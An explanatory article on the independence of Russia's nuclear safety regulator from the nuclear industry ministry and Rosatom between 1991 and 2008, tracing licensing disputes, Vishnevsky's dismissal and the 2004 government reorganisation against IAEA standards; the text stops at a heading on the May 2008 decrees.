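# Russia's nuclear regulator and Rosatom: what happened when one state corporation held promotion and safety roles

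## What does an independent nuclear regulator do, and who held that role in Russia?

Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, builds and runs the country's nuclear power plants, sells reactors and fuel abroad, and manages the nuclear weapons complex. Rostekhnadzor, a federal inspectorate that also covers mines and heavy industry, licenses and inspects the civil plants. Rosatom goes back to the Ministry of Atomic Energy (Minatom), and Rostekhnadzor to a separate nuclear regulator, Gosatomnadzor (GAN), both of which Russia set up as the Soviet Union broke apart.

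Minatom and its successors have been responsible for expanding the nuclear industry and running it safely, with Gosatomnadzor and its successors responsible for checking them. The regulator's independence has varied a good deal since 1991, and a law of December 2007 gave Rosatom some safety powers of its own.

### One reactor, from design to shutdown

A nuclear regulator writes binding safety rules, issues licences, reviews safety cases, inspects facilities, and can penalise or stop an operator. A promoter is responsible for expanding the industry by building, operating, financing, selling or exporting its products. Regulators and promoters deal with each other at every stage of a reactor's life.

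A company that wants to build a nuclear reactor picks a site and a design, raises the money and hires contractors. It also writes a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by calculations and tests, that the reactor will keep its radioactive material contained even if equipment fails or staff make mistakes. The regulator's engineers compare the safety case with the rules, question its assumptions and ask for changes before granting or refusing a construction licence.

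During construction, inspectors check that the company is building the plant the regulator approved. Commissioning tests come next. If the results match the design, the regulator issues an operating licence that limits how the company may run the reactor. The company sells the electricity, trains the staff and maintains the plant, and it must report significant incidents to the regulator. If the company breaks the terms of its licence, the regulator can change, suspend or withdraw the licence. When the reactor closes, the company removes the fuel and plans the dismantling, and the regulator must approve the plan.

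The main treaty on the safety of civil nuclear power is the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that sets nuclear safety standards. Article 7 requires states to have such a system, with national safety rules, licensing, inspection and enforcement. Article 9 leaves prime responsibility for safety with the licence holder. An operator therefore needs its own safety engineers, and employing them does not mean it has taken over the regulator's work.

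The argument for an outside check is that the operator has concerns besides safety. A reactor shut down for repairs earns nothing, and the manager who decides whether an odd reading justifies a shutdown is also responsible for the year's output.

### Article 8 and the five tests of independence

Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires a state to give its regulator "adequate authority, competence and financial and human resources" and to ensure "an effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. A state can meet either requirement without meeting the other. A regulator with no ties to industry will find few safety problems if it has only a handful of engineers. A well-staffed inspectorate inside the ministry that builds the reactors may find many, but the minister may then delay action on them.

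The treaty requires states to separate the functions but leaves them a lot of room in how they organise this. It covers only land-based civil power plants and the fuel and waste facilities on their sites, so it excludes weapons factories and naval reactors. Enforcement is light. Governments report on their own compliance and discuss each other's reports confidentially at regular meetings. If two governments disagree about what the treaty means, they consult each other.

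More detailed standards come from the IAEA's *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety* (2016) and from guides on how to apply it. An IAEA guide on organising a regulatory body states that no regulator can be wholly independent of the state that funds it. The aim is "effective independence", meaning the freedom to make safety judgements and enforce them without pressure from conflicting interests. The guide adds that this need not make the regulator and the industry adversaries.

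Five questions drawn from these standards can test any regulator's independence. They are an interpretation of the IAEA's requirements and advice, and the IAEA does not publish them as a checklist.

- Who appoints the regulator's head, and who can dismiss them? The IAEA's handbook on nuclear law recommends fixed terms and limits on removal for political reasons. Its model clause allows dismissal only for malfeasance, abuse of office or a crime. This is advice to people drafting laws, so it carries less weight than a treaty duty.
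- Who controls its money and staff? According to the IAEA guide, the parts of government that develop, promote or operate nuclear technology should not decide or approve the regulator's budget. Nor should the budget depend on fines. The guide also treats expertise as part of independence, since a regulator without enough engineers of its own cannot judge what others tell it.
- Who writes the rules? The Convention requires only that national safety rules exist. The handbook's model law goes further and gives the regulator the power to issue them.
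- Does it have access to sites and information? Article 7 requires inspection, and Article 19 requires licence holders to report significant incidents promptly.
- Can it stop work? Article 7 lists suspending and revoking licences among the means of enforcement.

The first two tests concern the regulator's position in government, and official documents usually show whether it meets them. Access and the power to stop work are harder to judge from documents, because a regulator may hold a power in law for years without managing to use it. The IAEA handbook also warns that organisational relationships alone do not show whether a regulator is effectively independent.

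### The Soviet inheritance

For most of the Soviet period, the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which made nuclear weapons and designed and built nuclear power plants, also helped supervise the plants' safety. Rostekhnadzor's *History*, a chronology on the regulator's website, records that in 1970 the Soviet government divided supervision between this ministry, a department of the health ministry and the industrial safety inspectorate. Two years later the ministry gained a special inspectorate for nuclear safety. The government did not create a separate state committee, Gosatomenergonadzor, until 19 July 1983, and it was still new and weak when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986. INSAG, a group of experts advising the IAEA, later concluded that the USSR had no strong and independent regulatory regime at the time. Soviet authorities had approved the basic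 design of the Chernobyl type of reactor even though it failed many of their own design requirements. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, the committee grew stronger after the accident, and its specialists helped correct the official Soviet account, which had heavily blamed the plant's operators. In 1989 the government merged the committee with the industrial safety inspectorate to form Gospromatomnadzor, and in 1991 Russia took over the part of that body on its own territory.

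### Two lines of succession

Sources disagree about when Gosatomnadzor began. Rostekhnadzor's chronology gives 31 December 1991, while an industry overview that Nuclear Engineering International published in about 1998 gives 1992. The decrees are earlier than both dates.

On 31 August 1991, when Russia was still a Soviet republic (the RSFSR), its president, Boris Yeltsin, signed a decree reorganising nuclear and radiation safety supervision. The decree, *О реорганизации органов государственного надзора за ядерной и радиационной безопасностью* (1991), turned a month-old radiation safety committee into Gosatomnadzor. A later decree, *О реорганизации государственного надзора за ядерной и радиационной безопасностью в РСФСР* (1991), put Gosatomnadzor directly under the presidency on 3 December.

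The regulator's full name changed more often than its short name. FBIS's *Russian Federal Inspectorate for Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2002), a directory entry from a US government service that monitored foreign media, lists it as a state committee until 30 September 1992, a federal service for the next six weeks, and a "federal inspectorate" from 12 November 1992. These dates come from the directory, not from the decrees.

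Sources also disagree about when the Soviet committee was created. SEC NRS's *About centre*, a page from the regulator's technical centre, traces it to a resolution of February 1987. But the resolution's title refers to improving supervision, which suggests that some supervision already existed, and Nuclear Engineering International's overview and Rostekhnadzor both give 1983.

The Soviet government created a ministry for atomic power after Chernobyl and merged it with the Ministry of Medium Machine Building in 1989. In January 1992 Russia set up Minatom, which took over the merged ministry's functions, staff and assets in Russia, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Ministry for Atomic Energy (Minatom)*. In 2004 Minatom became a federal agency, and the government merged the nuclear regulator into a general inspectorate. The name "Rosatom" referred first to the federal agency,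 which existed from 2004 to 2007, and then to the state corporation.

The body above Rostekhnadzor has also changed. Rostekhnadzor moved from the government to a ministry in 2008 and back in 2010, according to *Federal Service for Environmental, Technological, and Nuclear Oversight (Rostekhnadzor)*, a profile by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats.

| Line | Body | Dates | Superior authority |
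|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | Minatom | January 1992 to 2004 | Government; the President appointed the minister |
| Industry | The Rosatom agency | 2004 to 2007 | Government |
| Industry | Rosatom, the state corporation | Since December 2007 | No ministry; the President appoints its head |
| Regulator | Gosatomnadzor | 31 August 1991 to 9 March 2004 | The President, from 3 December 1991 |
| Regulator | Federal Nuclear Supervision Service | 9 March to 20 May 2004 | None named in Rostekhnadzor's chronology |
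| Regulator | Rostekhnadzor | Since 20 May 2004 | Government until May 2008; Ministry of Natural Resources and Ecology until 2010; Government since |

Gosatomnadzor started with considerable standing. Yeltsin wrote that the December decree was meant to raise the status of state supervision. He asked his vice-president, Alexander Rutskoi, to oversee the new body, named Yuri Vishnevsky its chairman, and transferred to it the Soviet inspectorate's staff quotas, funds and buildings in Russia. The IAEA handbook describes this kind of direct line to the president, with no industrial ministry in between, as often advantageous.

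However, the decrees set no term of office for Gosatomnadzor's chairman and no limits on dismissing him. Vishnevsky's position therefore depended on President Yeltsin's goodwill, though FBIS still listed him as head in 2002. The August decree had made Gosatomnadzor responsible for regulating the safe use of nuclear materials and atomic energy, with no exception for military sites. The December decree cancelled the August provisions on the committee and did not list its tasks again, so its powers had to come from later documents, chiefly the Law on the Use of Atomic Energy of November 1995.

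### What one ministry held in 1997

According to the Federation of American Scientists, by the late 1990s Gosatomnadzor was licensing and inspecting civil nuclear facilities and writing safety rules. All the power plants it inspected except the Leningrad plant, which was a separate operating utility, belonged to Rosenergoatom, an operator within Minatom.

Minatom had many other duties under its statute, the Russian Federation Government's *On the Russian Federation Ministry of Atomic Energy* (1997), which Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin approved on 5 April that year. It was responsible for developing, testing and producing nuclear weapons. It also managed the industry's enterprises, approved the charters of state-owned firms, signed and ended their managers' contracts, and set investment and research policy. It helped to run nuclear exports and studied foreign markets for the industry's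 products.

The same statute gave Minatom a long list of safety duties. Many are normal for any large operator, such as preparing for accidents, training safety staff, and guarding and accounting for nuclear material. Article 9 of the Convention requires someone on the industry's side to do these things.

Minatom also had duties that belonged more naturally to a regulator. It developed federal standards and regulations for the use of atomic energy with other agencies. It took part in issuing licences to enterprises in its own nuclear complex and decided which of its subordinate enterprises were fit to operate a nuclear installation. It organised shipments of nuclear material and was also the state's competent body on nuclear and radiation safety for those shipments. Its government-assigned safety tasks included work on the "formulation of public opinion" about how reliable and safe nuclear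 facilities were.

The minister was in charge of all of this. He ran the ministry on what the statute calls "the principle of singular authority", and his orders bound the enterprises as well as the ministry's staff. If a plant's production target conflicted with its repair schedule, he was responsible for both.

Russia was not necessarily in breach of Article 8, because it had a separate regulator and Minatom only shared in rule-making and licensing. But the statute did not define how large a part Minatom played in licensing, or who would prevail if it and Gosatomnadzor disagreed. The statute also required Minatom to provide "the necessary information" on its enterprises to the safety regulators, whom it listed in the same sentence as public associations and the mass media. It did not specify who would decide what was necessary.

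## Why did Gosatomnadzor clash with the nuclear ministry?

Minatom's statute left open who would prevail when the ministry and the regulator disagreed. They disagreed mostly about licences. Minatom needed to keep old plants running and find new income, and Gosatomnadzor could refuse to license work it thought unsafe. They also argued about where civil nuclear work ended and military work began. The government or the President usually made the final decision.

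Much of the evidence comes from Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group with good contacts inside Gosatomnadzor. Bellona was not neutral, since it opposed the plan to burn weapons plutonium in Russian power reactors and persuaded Norway's parliament to back a role for Gosatomnadzor in every Norwegian nuclear aid project. Official texts, the trade press, a US government-funded study and an interview with Gosatomnadzor's head, Yuri Vishnevsky, confirm a good part of Bellona's account and correct some of its details.

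### The loss of the military sites

According to Bellona's Kudrik (1997), a presidential decree of 16 September 1993 gave Gosatomnadzor authority over all sites with nuclear or radiation hazards, military as well as civil. The Defence Ministry had its own nuclear safety inspectorate and did not want civilians at its submarine bases. In July 1995 President Yeltsin took the military sites away from Gosatomnadzor and left them to that inspectorate.

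Vishnevsky objected at a news conference that September that Yeltsin had barred civilian inspectors from the military-industrial complex, according to *Russia's Nuclear Watchdog Worried* (1995), a news item from the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. He was especially worried about how the military stored and transported fuel from submarine reactors.

According to Kudrik (2000), the military inspectors persuaded the President that civilian inspections would make state secrets harder to protect. Kudrik suspects that they also wanted to keep their high ranks, which a rival agency might have put at risk, but he offers no evidence for this. His article gives two dates for the loss of naval oversight, 1993 and 1995. The later date is right. The Jamestown Foundation reported the decision at the time, and Vishnevsky later mentioned amendments to his agency's statute in both years.

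Russia left its submarine bases without a licensing body, although it could have addressed real concerns about secrecy by vetting the inspectors. The Defence Ministry's inspectorate asked for licensing powers, but the Ministry of Justice refused because the inspectorate lacked the competence. Naval reactors therefore ran on orders from the Defence Ministry, which also operated them.

Shipyards were harder to classify because they belonged to a different ministry and, by the mid-1990s, many were dismantling old submarines. Gosatomnadzor's inspectors kept working there until new licensing rules in 1997 made it unclear whether they had the right to. Anatoly Prokhorov, the chief inspector at the Nerpa yard, told Bellona that headquarters had asked inspectors to recommend that yard managers apply for licences, even though Gosatomnadzor was no longer responsible for them.

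Later reports support Vishnevsky's worry about the fuel. Bellona (2002) reported that Gosatomnadzor had warned about cracks in the rail cars that carried spent submarine fuel, and that inspections had also found cracks in the casks. Bellona (2003) described how a plug and part of a fuel assembly fell out of the bottom of an old fuel container during an attempt to lift it. The container could not be moved from the site because it was in poor condition and there was no Gosatomnadzor licence.

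### The licensing powers of 1995 and 1997

Gosatomnadzor's position on civil sites improved over the same period. The Russian Federation's *Federal Law No.170 of 21 November 1995*, the Law on the Use of Atomic Energy, separated the bodies that manage nuclear energy, chiefly Minatom, from those that regulate its safety. The law gave the regulators the usual powers over rules, licences, inspections and penalties. Article 26 prohibits any activity carried out without a required licence.

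The law does not apply to nuclear weapons or military reactors. It left those to other legislation, and Kudrik found in 2000 that Russia had still not passed any. Article 7 lets the President make decisions on nuclear safety. Article 24 now describes the regulators as independent of other state authorities and of organisations that use atomic energy, but parliament amended it in 2004 and 2011, so the wording may have been different in the 1990s.

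Until 1997 many organisations worked on temporary permits. Gosatomnadzor had set up such a system for nuclear exports and imports by an order of November 1994. On 14 July 1997 Prime Minister Chernomyrdin replaced the temporary arrangements with government decree 865, which made Gosatomnadzor the only body able to license a long list of civil nuclear activities, from uranium mining to dismantling reactors.

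Under the decree, a company that wanted to operate a reactor first needed a document from its managing body, normally Minatom, recognising it as fit to do so. It then sent its application and safety case to Gosatomnadzor, whose staff had 15 days to check that the papers were complete. Experts reviewed the safety case, and inspectors could visit the site. Gosatomnadzor had to decide within 30 days of the end of the expert review and issue any licence within another 20 days.

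Gosatomnadzor could refuse a licence for three reasons: the application contained false information, experts found the safety case inadequate, or safety requirements were not met. It could suspend or revoke a licence if the holder broke the law, the licence conditions or an inspector's orders, and the holder then had to stop work. Anyone who thought officials had not followed the procedure could go to court. Licences lasted at least three years unless the applicant asked for a shorter term, although Kudrik reported that they lasted three years.

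These powers were strong on paper, but they did not cover "nuclear power installations of military application". The decree left unclear whether the reactor of a submarine due to be scrapped still counted as one.

### Mayak, Seversk and the power to stop work

Gosatomnadzor soon tried to use its powers against two of Minatom's most important sites. Mayak, in the Urals, reprocesses spent fuel by dissolving it to recover uranium and plutonium. Kudrik reports that Gosatomnadzor suspended Mayak's reprocessing licence in 1997 and that Minatom successfully lobbied to have the suspension lifted, so reprocessing never stopped. In 1999 Gosatomnadzor refused to license two old plutonium-producing reactors at Seversk, in Siberia, but they were still running without its approval in late 2000. Bellona is the only source for both episodes, and Kudrik does not name the official who overruled the regulator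 at Mayak.

A second attempt at Mayak went further. In January 2003 Vishnevsky refused to renew the reprocessing licence because the plant kept dumping radioactive waste into nearby waters. According to Bellona's Digges (2003), the shutdown lasted three months, until Gosatomnadzor restored the licence after Minatom promised to look into other ways of handling the waste. Journalists at the time suspected Minatom's influence. That June, however, the liberal opposition party Yabloko credited Vishnevsky with preventing any renewal. Digges is more specific about the sequence, and he discussed the case with Andrei Kislov, who headed the regulator's fuel-cycle department. If Digges is right, Gosatomnadzor temporarily halted one of Minatom's main plants and obtained a promise, though it is not clear that the dumping ended.

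Vishnevsky described other successes in an interview with Parthasarathy (1999), the secretary of India's nuclear regulator. He said Gosatomnadzor had more than 1,000 staff, four to five times as many as the Soviet regulator had before Chernobyl, and kept five resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. It also refused to license the old practice of putting radioactive waste underground unless the applicant gave further proof of safety. Vishnevsky was describing his own agency's work, and he named no sites.

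Foreign partners also praised Gosatomnadzor. *Phase 1 of the Regulatory Lepse Project* (2001), a report from Norway's radiation protection authority (DSA), covers the licensing of work on the Lepse, a ship that stored damaged spent fuel. In it, a Swedish project director and a Norwegian ambassador called the regulator's "constructive engagement" a very positive experience. Such cooperation rarely made the news, so Bellona's record of disputes probably gives too negative a picture of the regulator's ordinary work.

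Gosatomnadzor could fine violators, but neither Vishnevsky nor Bellona's reporters gave totals for fines, licences refused or work halted. Those totals would help to settle this.

### The submarine-fuel containers

In the late 1990s Russia had many laid-up submarines with spent fuel still aboard, and too few containers for it. AMEC, a joint environmental programme of the American, Norwegian and Russian militaries, developed a 40-tonne metal and concrete cask to transport and store the fuel. The Pentagon sponsored the work. The Izhora plant near St Petersburg showed a prototype to officials from the three countries in October 1999. According to Bellona's Nilsen (2000), Gosatomnadzor officials were calling the cask unsafe by early April 2000.

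On 7 April the plant put its first 12 containers on display. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Aleksandr Kolesnikov, a department head at Gosatomnadzor, then unexpectedly banned production and cancelled the plant's manufacturing licence. He said his department had never received the technical documents it needed for its review. According to Kudrik, Gosatomnadzor objected to faults in the design. Both may be true, since its officials could have seen enough of the prototype to worry about it without having all the documents.

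Valeriy Ageyev, who ran Minatom's department for security and emergencies, replied that Gosatomnadzor had no right to study or inspect the container. He had some grounds for this, since the fuel came from warships and the Defence Ministry was managing the project with a Minatom organisation called Nuklid. According to Bellona's Alimov (2002), a 1999 government decree, signed by Vladimir Putin as prime minister, had also ended Gosatomnadzor's licensing of nuclear materials in defence work, including the dismantling of submarines. But Gosatomnadzor had issued the plant's licence, and decree 865 gave it authority over the manufacture of equipment for storing nuclear materials.

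The government ended the argument on 20 June 2000 with a decree that gave Minatom the right to license military-related nuclear work. The decree also settled the dispute over the Seversk reactors in Minatom's favour. By November the Izhora plant was making the containers in series.

It is hard to judge whether the casks were unsafe. According to an account of the AMEC programme on Bellona's website, the "governing Russian authorities" approved the programme's designs before anyone built them, and experts from the partner countries independently reviewed the safety documents. That is a fair defence of the engineering, but those authorities could have been Minatom or the Defence Ministry rather than Gosatomnadzor. By January 2002 Minatom was planning to use a modified metal-concrete cask. The Sevmash shipyard built 60 containers for submarine fuel under an American aid programme between 2002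 and 2006 (Bellona 2007), but it is not clear whether they followed the disputed design.

So Gosatomnadzor may have been wrong about the casks. The government changed who issued the licence but did not resolve the technical question. In March 2001 it also issued decree 204, which reaffirmed Minatom's existing role as the safety authority for nuclear shipments.

### Minatom's case, and the Nigmatulin amendment

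Minatom was short of money. *The Russian Federation's Ministry of Atomic Energy* (Johnson 2000), a study for the US Department of Energy, put its budget at about $3 billion a year and its workforce at 556,000 scientists and engineers in more than 150 subsidiary organisations. Johnson found that the search for income from outside the state budget was the main influence on Minatom's international business. Yevgeny Adamov, the minister from March 1998, wanted to shrink the weapons complex and rely on income from power stations and exports. He also hoped to import other countries' spent fuel, which Minatom expected to bring in $20 billion over 20 years.

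In an interview with the newspaper *Segodnya*, which Kudrik summarised, Vishnevsky attacked both the fuel imports and Adamov's plans for old reactors. Twelve of Russia's 29 reactors were due to start closing from 2002, and there was no money to build new ones, which cost about $1 billion each. Both men therefore expected to extend the lives of old reactors, but they disagreed about the cost. Adamov wanted to spend $70 to $90 per kilowatt of capacity on upgrades, while Gosatomnadzor thought safe operation would take $200 to $300.

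For a 440-megawatt reactor, a common Russian size, this means about $31–40 million under Adamov's plan and $88–132 million under Gosatomnadzor's. For twelve such reactors, the difference would be roughly $600 million to $1.2 billion, a large sum relative to Minatom's budget. It would still have been much cheaper than building new reactors.

Complaints about delay and duplicated review would also have had some basis. Decree 865 required an operator to submit Minatom's certificate of fitness, a state environmental review, a sanitary permit and, for power plants, a fire protection report before Gosatomnadzor began its own assessment. The decree set deadlines for the administrative steps but left the length of the expert review to Gosatomnadzor's procedures. Vishnevsky told Parthasarathy that his agency liked to give a task to one institute and have another check the results, and that the applicant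 paid. He saw this competition between institutes as a safeguard, though a plant manager with a tight budget might have objected to paying twice.

In Alimov's hostile summary, Minatom's own, broader argument was that it was responsible for creating and running the nuclear system, so it should also have most of the controls over that system. The idea that whoever is responsible for a result should control the work is common in management. The argument is weak here because Minatom already had internal controls and could strengthen them at any time, so taking over licensing would only have removed the outside check on them.

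In 2000 Robert Nigmatulin, a member of the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, proposed an amendment that would have moved all licensing from Gosatomnadzor to Minatom, where his brother Bulat was a deputy minister. Environmental groups appealed to President Putin to stop it. Kudrik thought these groups were Gosatomnadzor's only allies, and he reported that experts saw almost no chance of the amendment failing.

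The experts were wrong. In 2001 Nigmatulin and three other deputies introduced a bill with the same aim. Alimov found that by April 2002 two of the four had withdrawn their signatures and the cabinet had given the bill a negative opinion. Sergey Scherbakov, who handled Gosatomnadzor's relations with the Duma, expected the energy committee to stop the bill in May. He seems to have been right, because Gosatomnadzor was still granting and refusing civil licences in 2003.

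Alimov does not explain the cabinet's opinion, but he notes that a full transfer would have broken Russia's international obligations. The European Union's nuclear safety programmes required Gosatomnadzor's involvement, and several supported the regulator directly. Russia needed the aid, so the government that had given Minatom the military licences in 2000 had a practical reason to keep a separate regulator for civil plants.

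### Vishnevsky's retirement and Malyshev's appointment

Gosatomnadzor kept its civil licensing powers but then lost Vishnevsky, who had used them. On 23 June 2003 Prime Minister Mikhail Kasyanov signed an order retiring him; he had reached the legal retirement age of 60. Digges reports that Vishnevsky did not receive the order until 27 June and that his staff learned of it on 30 June. The next order in the series appointed Andrei Malyshev, the deputy nuclear minister responsible for building power plants, as his successor.

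The stated reason, the age limit, was legally sound. Kislov, a close associate of Vishnevsky, said on the record that everyone had followed Russian law and denied that behind-the-scenes politics were involved. But the government did not apply the limit consistently. Vishnevsky's first deputy, Alexander Dmitriev, was still in his post at 63, and two senior Minatom officials had stayed until they were 68. The Duma was also considering a bill to raise the limit to 65.

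Johnson had noticed the same thing in a case unrelated to the regulator. In October 1999 Putin, then prime minister, removed Viktor Mikhaylov, a former nuclear minister who opposed Adamov's reforms, saying he had reached retirement age. Johnson found this "highly suspect" because older officials kept their jobs. Retirement age seems to have been a convenient reason to remove senior officials who had fallen out of favour, both inside and outside Minatom.

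It is less clear who wanted Vishnevsky gone. Yabloko's *The last professional resigns from management of the nuclear power sector* (2003) attributed his dismissal to his insistence on the law and his opposition to importing nuclear waste. The party found it odd that a prime minister had dismissed a presidential appointee while Putin was abroad, and suggested Putin might not have known. Other observers thought Putin had gone abroad to distance himself from the decision. The newspaper *Novaya Gazeta* suspected the nuclear minister, Alexander Rumyantsev, of sending Kasyanov the papers after promising to seek an extension. An anonymous Kremlin official told Digges (2003) that the closure at Mayak had finally prompted the dismissal, and that Kasyanov had drafted a letter then calling Vishnevsky unsuitable for his post. Most of those who described the motives would not give their names, so the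 pattern in how the age limit was applied is better evidence than any of these accounts.

In April 2005 Bellona (2005) reported that Vishnevsky faced criminal charges over $1.6 million that he had allegedly failed to return to the state budget. His lawyer said there were receipts showing that the money had been returned to Gosatomnadzor's account. The government had not mentioned any such matter when it retired him almost two years earlier.

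The appointment of Malyshev, who had also run Atomstroiproekt, the organisation that built Russian nuclear plants abroad, alarmed critics. Vladimir Chuprov of Greenpeace said the ministry had "taken down the last barrier to uncontrolled nuclear expansion in Russia". Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, called the appointment a step backward because Minatom was essentially a promotional agency. Some Gosatomnadzor staff feared a purge, although none had happened by late July.

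Malyshev answered in his first interview, published in The Moscow Times as *Nuclear Watchdog Chief's Vow*. He said the regulator was independent, and that he had believed it should be even when he worked at the ministry. He also said his experience in design and construction qualified him for the job. He promised to judge each spent-fuel import project against the legal safety criteria. Parliament had legalised such imports in 2001 over Vishnevsky's objections.

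An industry background does not disqualify a regulator. Vishnevsky worked at a Siberian plant for about two decades before he became an inspector, and he told Parthasarathy that Gosatomnadzor recruited only people with industrial experience. Malyshev's case was different because he came straight from the ministry's leadership and might have to rule on reactor projects he had promoted there.

His critics also pointed to one of his first acts, a five-year licence extension for the Kola plant's oldest reactor, whose design life had ended on 29 June. This is weak evidence against him, because he had taken over on 2 July and under decree 865 such a decision came at the end of a long review, most of which must have taken place under Vishnevsky.

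### The five tests in 2003

By mid-2003 Gosatomnadzor was weakest on how its head was appointed. He had no fixed term to protect him, and the prime minister could retire him at 60 while letting others of the same age stay. The government then chose his successor, Malyshev, from the leadership of the ministry that Gosatomnadzor regulated. Malyshev may have meant what he said about independence, but he could see from his predecessor's case that the government could remove him too.

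Money was a smaller problem. The federal budget, not Minatom, funded Gosatomnadzor. Licence fees went into the same budget, so the regulator gained nothing by granting more licences. But its staff of about 1,000 regulated an industry some 500 times larger, and the Nordic officials who praised its work on the Lepse noted that some tasks would otherwise have been impossible for financial reasons. Gosatomnadzor had its own technical and training centres but also relied on outside institutes, including Minatom's, for research and reviews.

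Gosatomnadzor did fairly well on writing rules, because it could put a rule into force even though Minatom could influence the draft. SEC NRS's *Federal Standards and Rules in the Field of Atomic Energy Use* lists a rule on simulators for training control-room operators that Gosatomnadzor approved alone on 15 April 1997, ten days after the government confirmed Minatom's part in developing such standards.

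Gosatomnadzor had resident inspectors at every civil power plant, but military sites had been closed to its inspectors since 1995. The decrees of 1999 and 2000 extended this restriction to submarine dismantling and the Seversk reactors. From 1996, according to Kudrik, Gosatomnadzor marked its annual reports for internal use only, which made it harder for outsiders to check what the inspectors had found. However, Vishnevsky sent monthly safety summaries to news agencies.

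Gosatomnadzor had the legal power to stop work, and sometimes had it in practice. Vishnevsky told Parthasarathy that if an operator ignored his directives, he would send his remarks to the ministry. This gave him little leverage where the ministry owned the operator, as at Mayak and Seversk, and the plants kept running in 1997 and 1999. Mayak did stop for three months in 2003, and Vishnevsky was out of office before the end of June that year.

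## How did the regulator lose its separate status between 2004 and 2008?

President Putin abolished Gosatomnadzor, the nuclear regulator, on 9 March 2004 as a small part of a reorganisation of the whole federal government. For the next ten weeks the regulator was under the same ministry as the nuclear industry. It then became part of Rostekhnadzor, which reported directly to the government. In May 2008 a second reorganisation put Rostekhnadzor under the Ministry of Natural Resources and Ecology and took away its power to write nuclear safety rules.

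### Ministries, services and agencies

Dmitry Kozak, who had managed Putin's re-election campaign, had a few weeks to redesign the executive branch. According to *The 2004 Russian Government Reforms* (Chuen, 2008), he aimed to reduce waste and duplication. He divided the government's work among three kinds of body. Ministries would set policy and draft laws, services would inspect and enforce, and agencies would provide public services and manage state property.

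Putin put this into law with decree 314 of 9 March. Garant's *Monitoring of the Federal Legislation dated 10.03.2004* (2004), a digest from a Russian legal information company, explains that only ministries could now issue binding general rules. Services, which the ministries managed, could only decide individual cases. The decree dissolved 24 bodies and created 42.

Separating rule-writing from inspection keeps inspectors from inventing requirements to suit themselves. It suits nuclear regulation less well than other fields, because the engineers who review safety cases are often the people who know where the rules are weak. The IAEA's model law gives both jobs to the regulator.

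The March decree turned Minatom into the Rosatom agency and Gosatomnadzor into the Federal Nuclear Supervision Service. Both came under the new Ministry of Industry and Energy. Government decree 179 of 7 April made the ministry responsible for coordinating and controlling both bodies, for atomic energy policy and for approving nuclear safety rules. Under government decree 192 of the same day, the nuclear service continued to license and inspect civil sites, with up to 155 posts at headquarters and 1,214 in the regions.

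One minister was therefore responsible both for expanding the nuclear industry and for checking its safety, which is hard to reconcile with the separation that Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires. Chuen reports that the regulator's officials were unsure in late March how independent they would be. The Rosatom agency objected to its own lower status, arguing that it would make international cooperation difficult.

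Putin revised the structure on 20 May. Commentators saw the influence of the new prime minister, Mikhail Fradkov, who gained direct control of more government bodies. Putin moved the nuclear regulator out of the Ministry of Industry and Energy, but merged it with the services that supervised industrial safety and the environment instead of making it a separate body again. Chuen gives no official reason for the merger. The most likely explanation is that it was meant to cut duplication, which was the general aim of the reform.

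### Reactors, mines and gas networks

The regulator regained legal standing when the government approved Rostekhnadzor's statute in decree 401 on 30 July 2004. The decree named Rostekhnadzor as Russia's regulator under the Convention on Nuclear Safety and as the state regulator of safety in the use of atomic energy. Rostekhnadzor reported to the government, could propose laws and could issue nuclear safety rules on its own authority. NTI concludes that the merger did not change the nuclear mandate in the 1995 Law on the Use of Atomic Energy, and the statute supports this conclusion.

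The regulator's nuclear specialists nevertheless lost standing. In April the nuclear service had 1,369 permitted posts, all for nuclear work. Rostekhnadzor had 13,119, so nuclear posts made up about a tenth of the new body if every one survived the merger. Only seven of the 25 kinds of licensed activity listed in its statute were nuclear. The others included running oil pipelines, gas networks and chemical plants, surveying mines and handling dangerous waste. Rostekhnadzor also supervised dams, industrial explosives, air pollution and the readiness of mine rescue teams.

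Gosatomnadzor's chairman had dealt with one industry and could take a dispute with Minatom directly to the top of government. In Rostekhnadzor, the senior nuclear official might be one of five deputies to a head whose attention also went to the most recent mine or pipeline explosion.

The merger could spare a nuclear plant's operator from dealing with several sets of officials, because a combined inspectorate would cover the plant's cranes, pressure vessels and high-voltage equipment as well as its reactor. But the reform also created new overlaps. Decree 401 gave Rostekhnadzor and the Ministry of Natural Resources two months to propose ways to end duplication between Rostekhnadzor and the ministry's environmental inspectorate.

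Chuen worried more about the Rosatom agency's new statute, which the government had approved on 28 June. She noted that Minatom had a duty to inform the safety regulators, whereas the new agency had the right to issue rules dividing work on environmental assessments and design documents among federal bodies. She feared that the agency could use this right to take powers away from the inspectorate. The new statute also dropped a requirement to consider industrial and environmental safety when choosing sites. Chuen was writing before Rostekhnadzor had its own statute, and decree 401 left it in charge of nuclear licensing and inspection, so her worst fears did not come true that summer.

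Other observers disagreed about whether the industry had gained. Bellona (2005) reported criticism from the environmental group Ecodefense and concluded that the nuclear industry had gained power. Nuclear Engineering International called the Rosatom agency an "emasculated version" of Minatom, with fewer staff and powers. The magazine also quoted Vladimir Asmolov of the Kurchatov Institute, Russia's main nuclear research centre, who thought the reforms had nothing to do with efficiency. Both descriptions of the agency are partly right, because it lost its ministerial rank and the right to propose laws in March but recovered that right in June.

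For a time Rostekhnadzor had a head who knew the nuclear industry. Fradkov made Malyshev its deputy head on 1 July 2004 and acting head the next day (Dalton 2004, *Malyshev Appointed Acting Head Of New Russian Regulatory Body*). Chuen expected his appointment to protect the nuclear side during the transition. In December 2005 General Konstantin Pulikovsky took over. He had commanded Russian forces in Chechnya and was notorious for shelling its capital, Grozny. Whatever people thought of Malyshev's ties to Minatom, he understood technical arguments about reactors, and the government evidently no longer considered this necessary in the head of its nuclear regulator.

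### The decrees of May 2008

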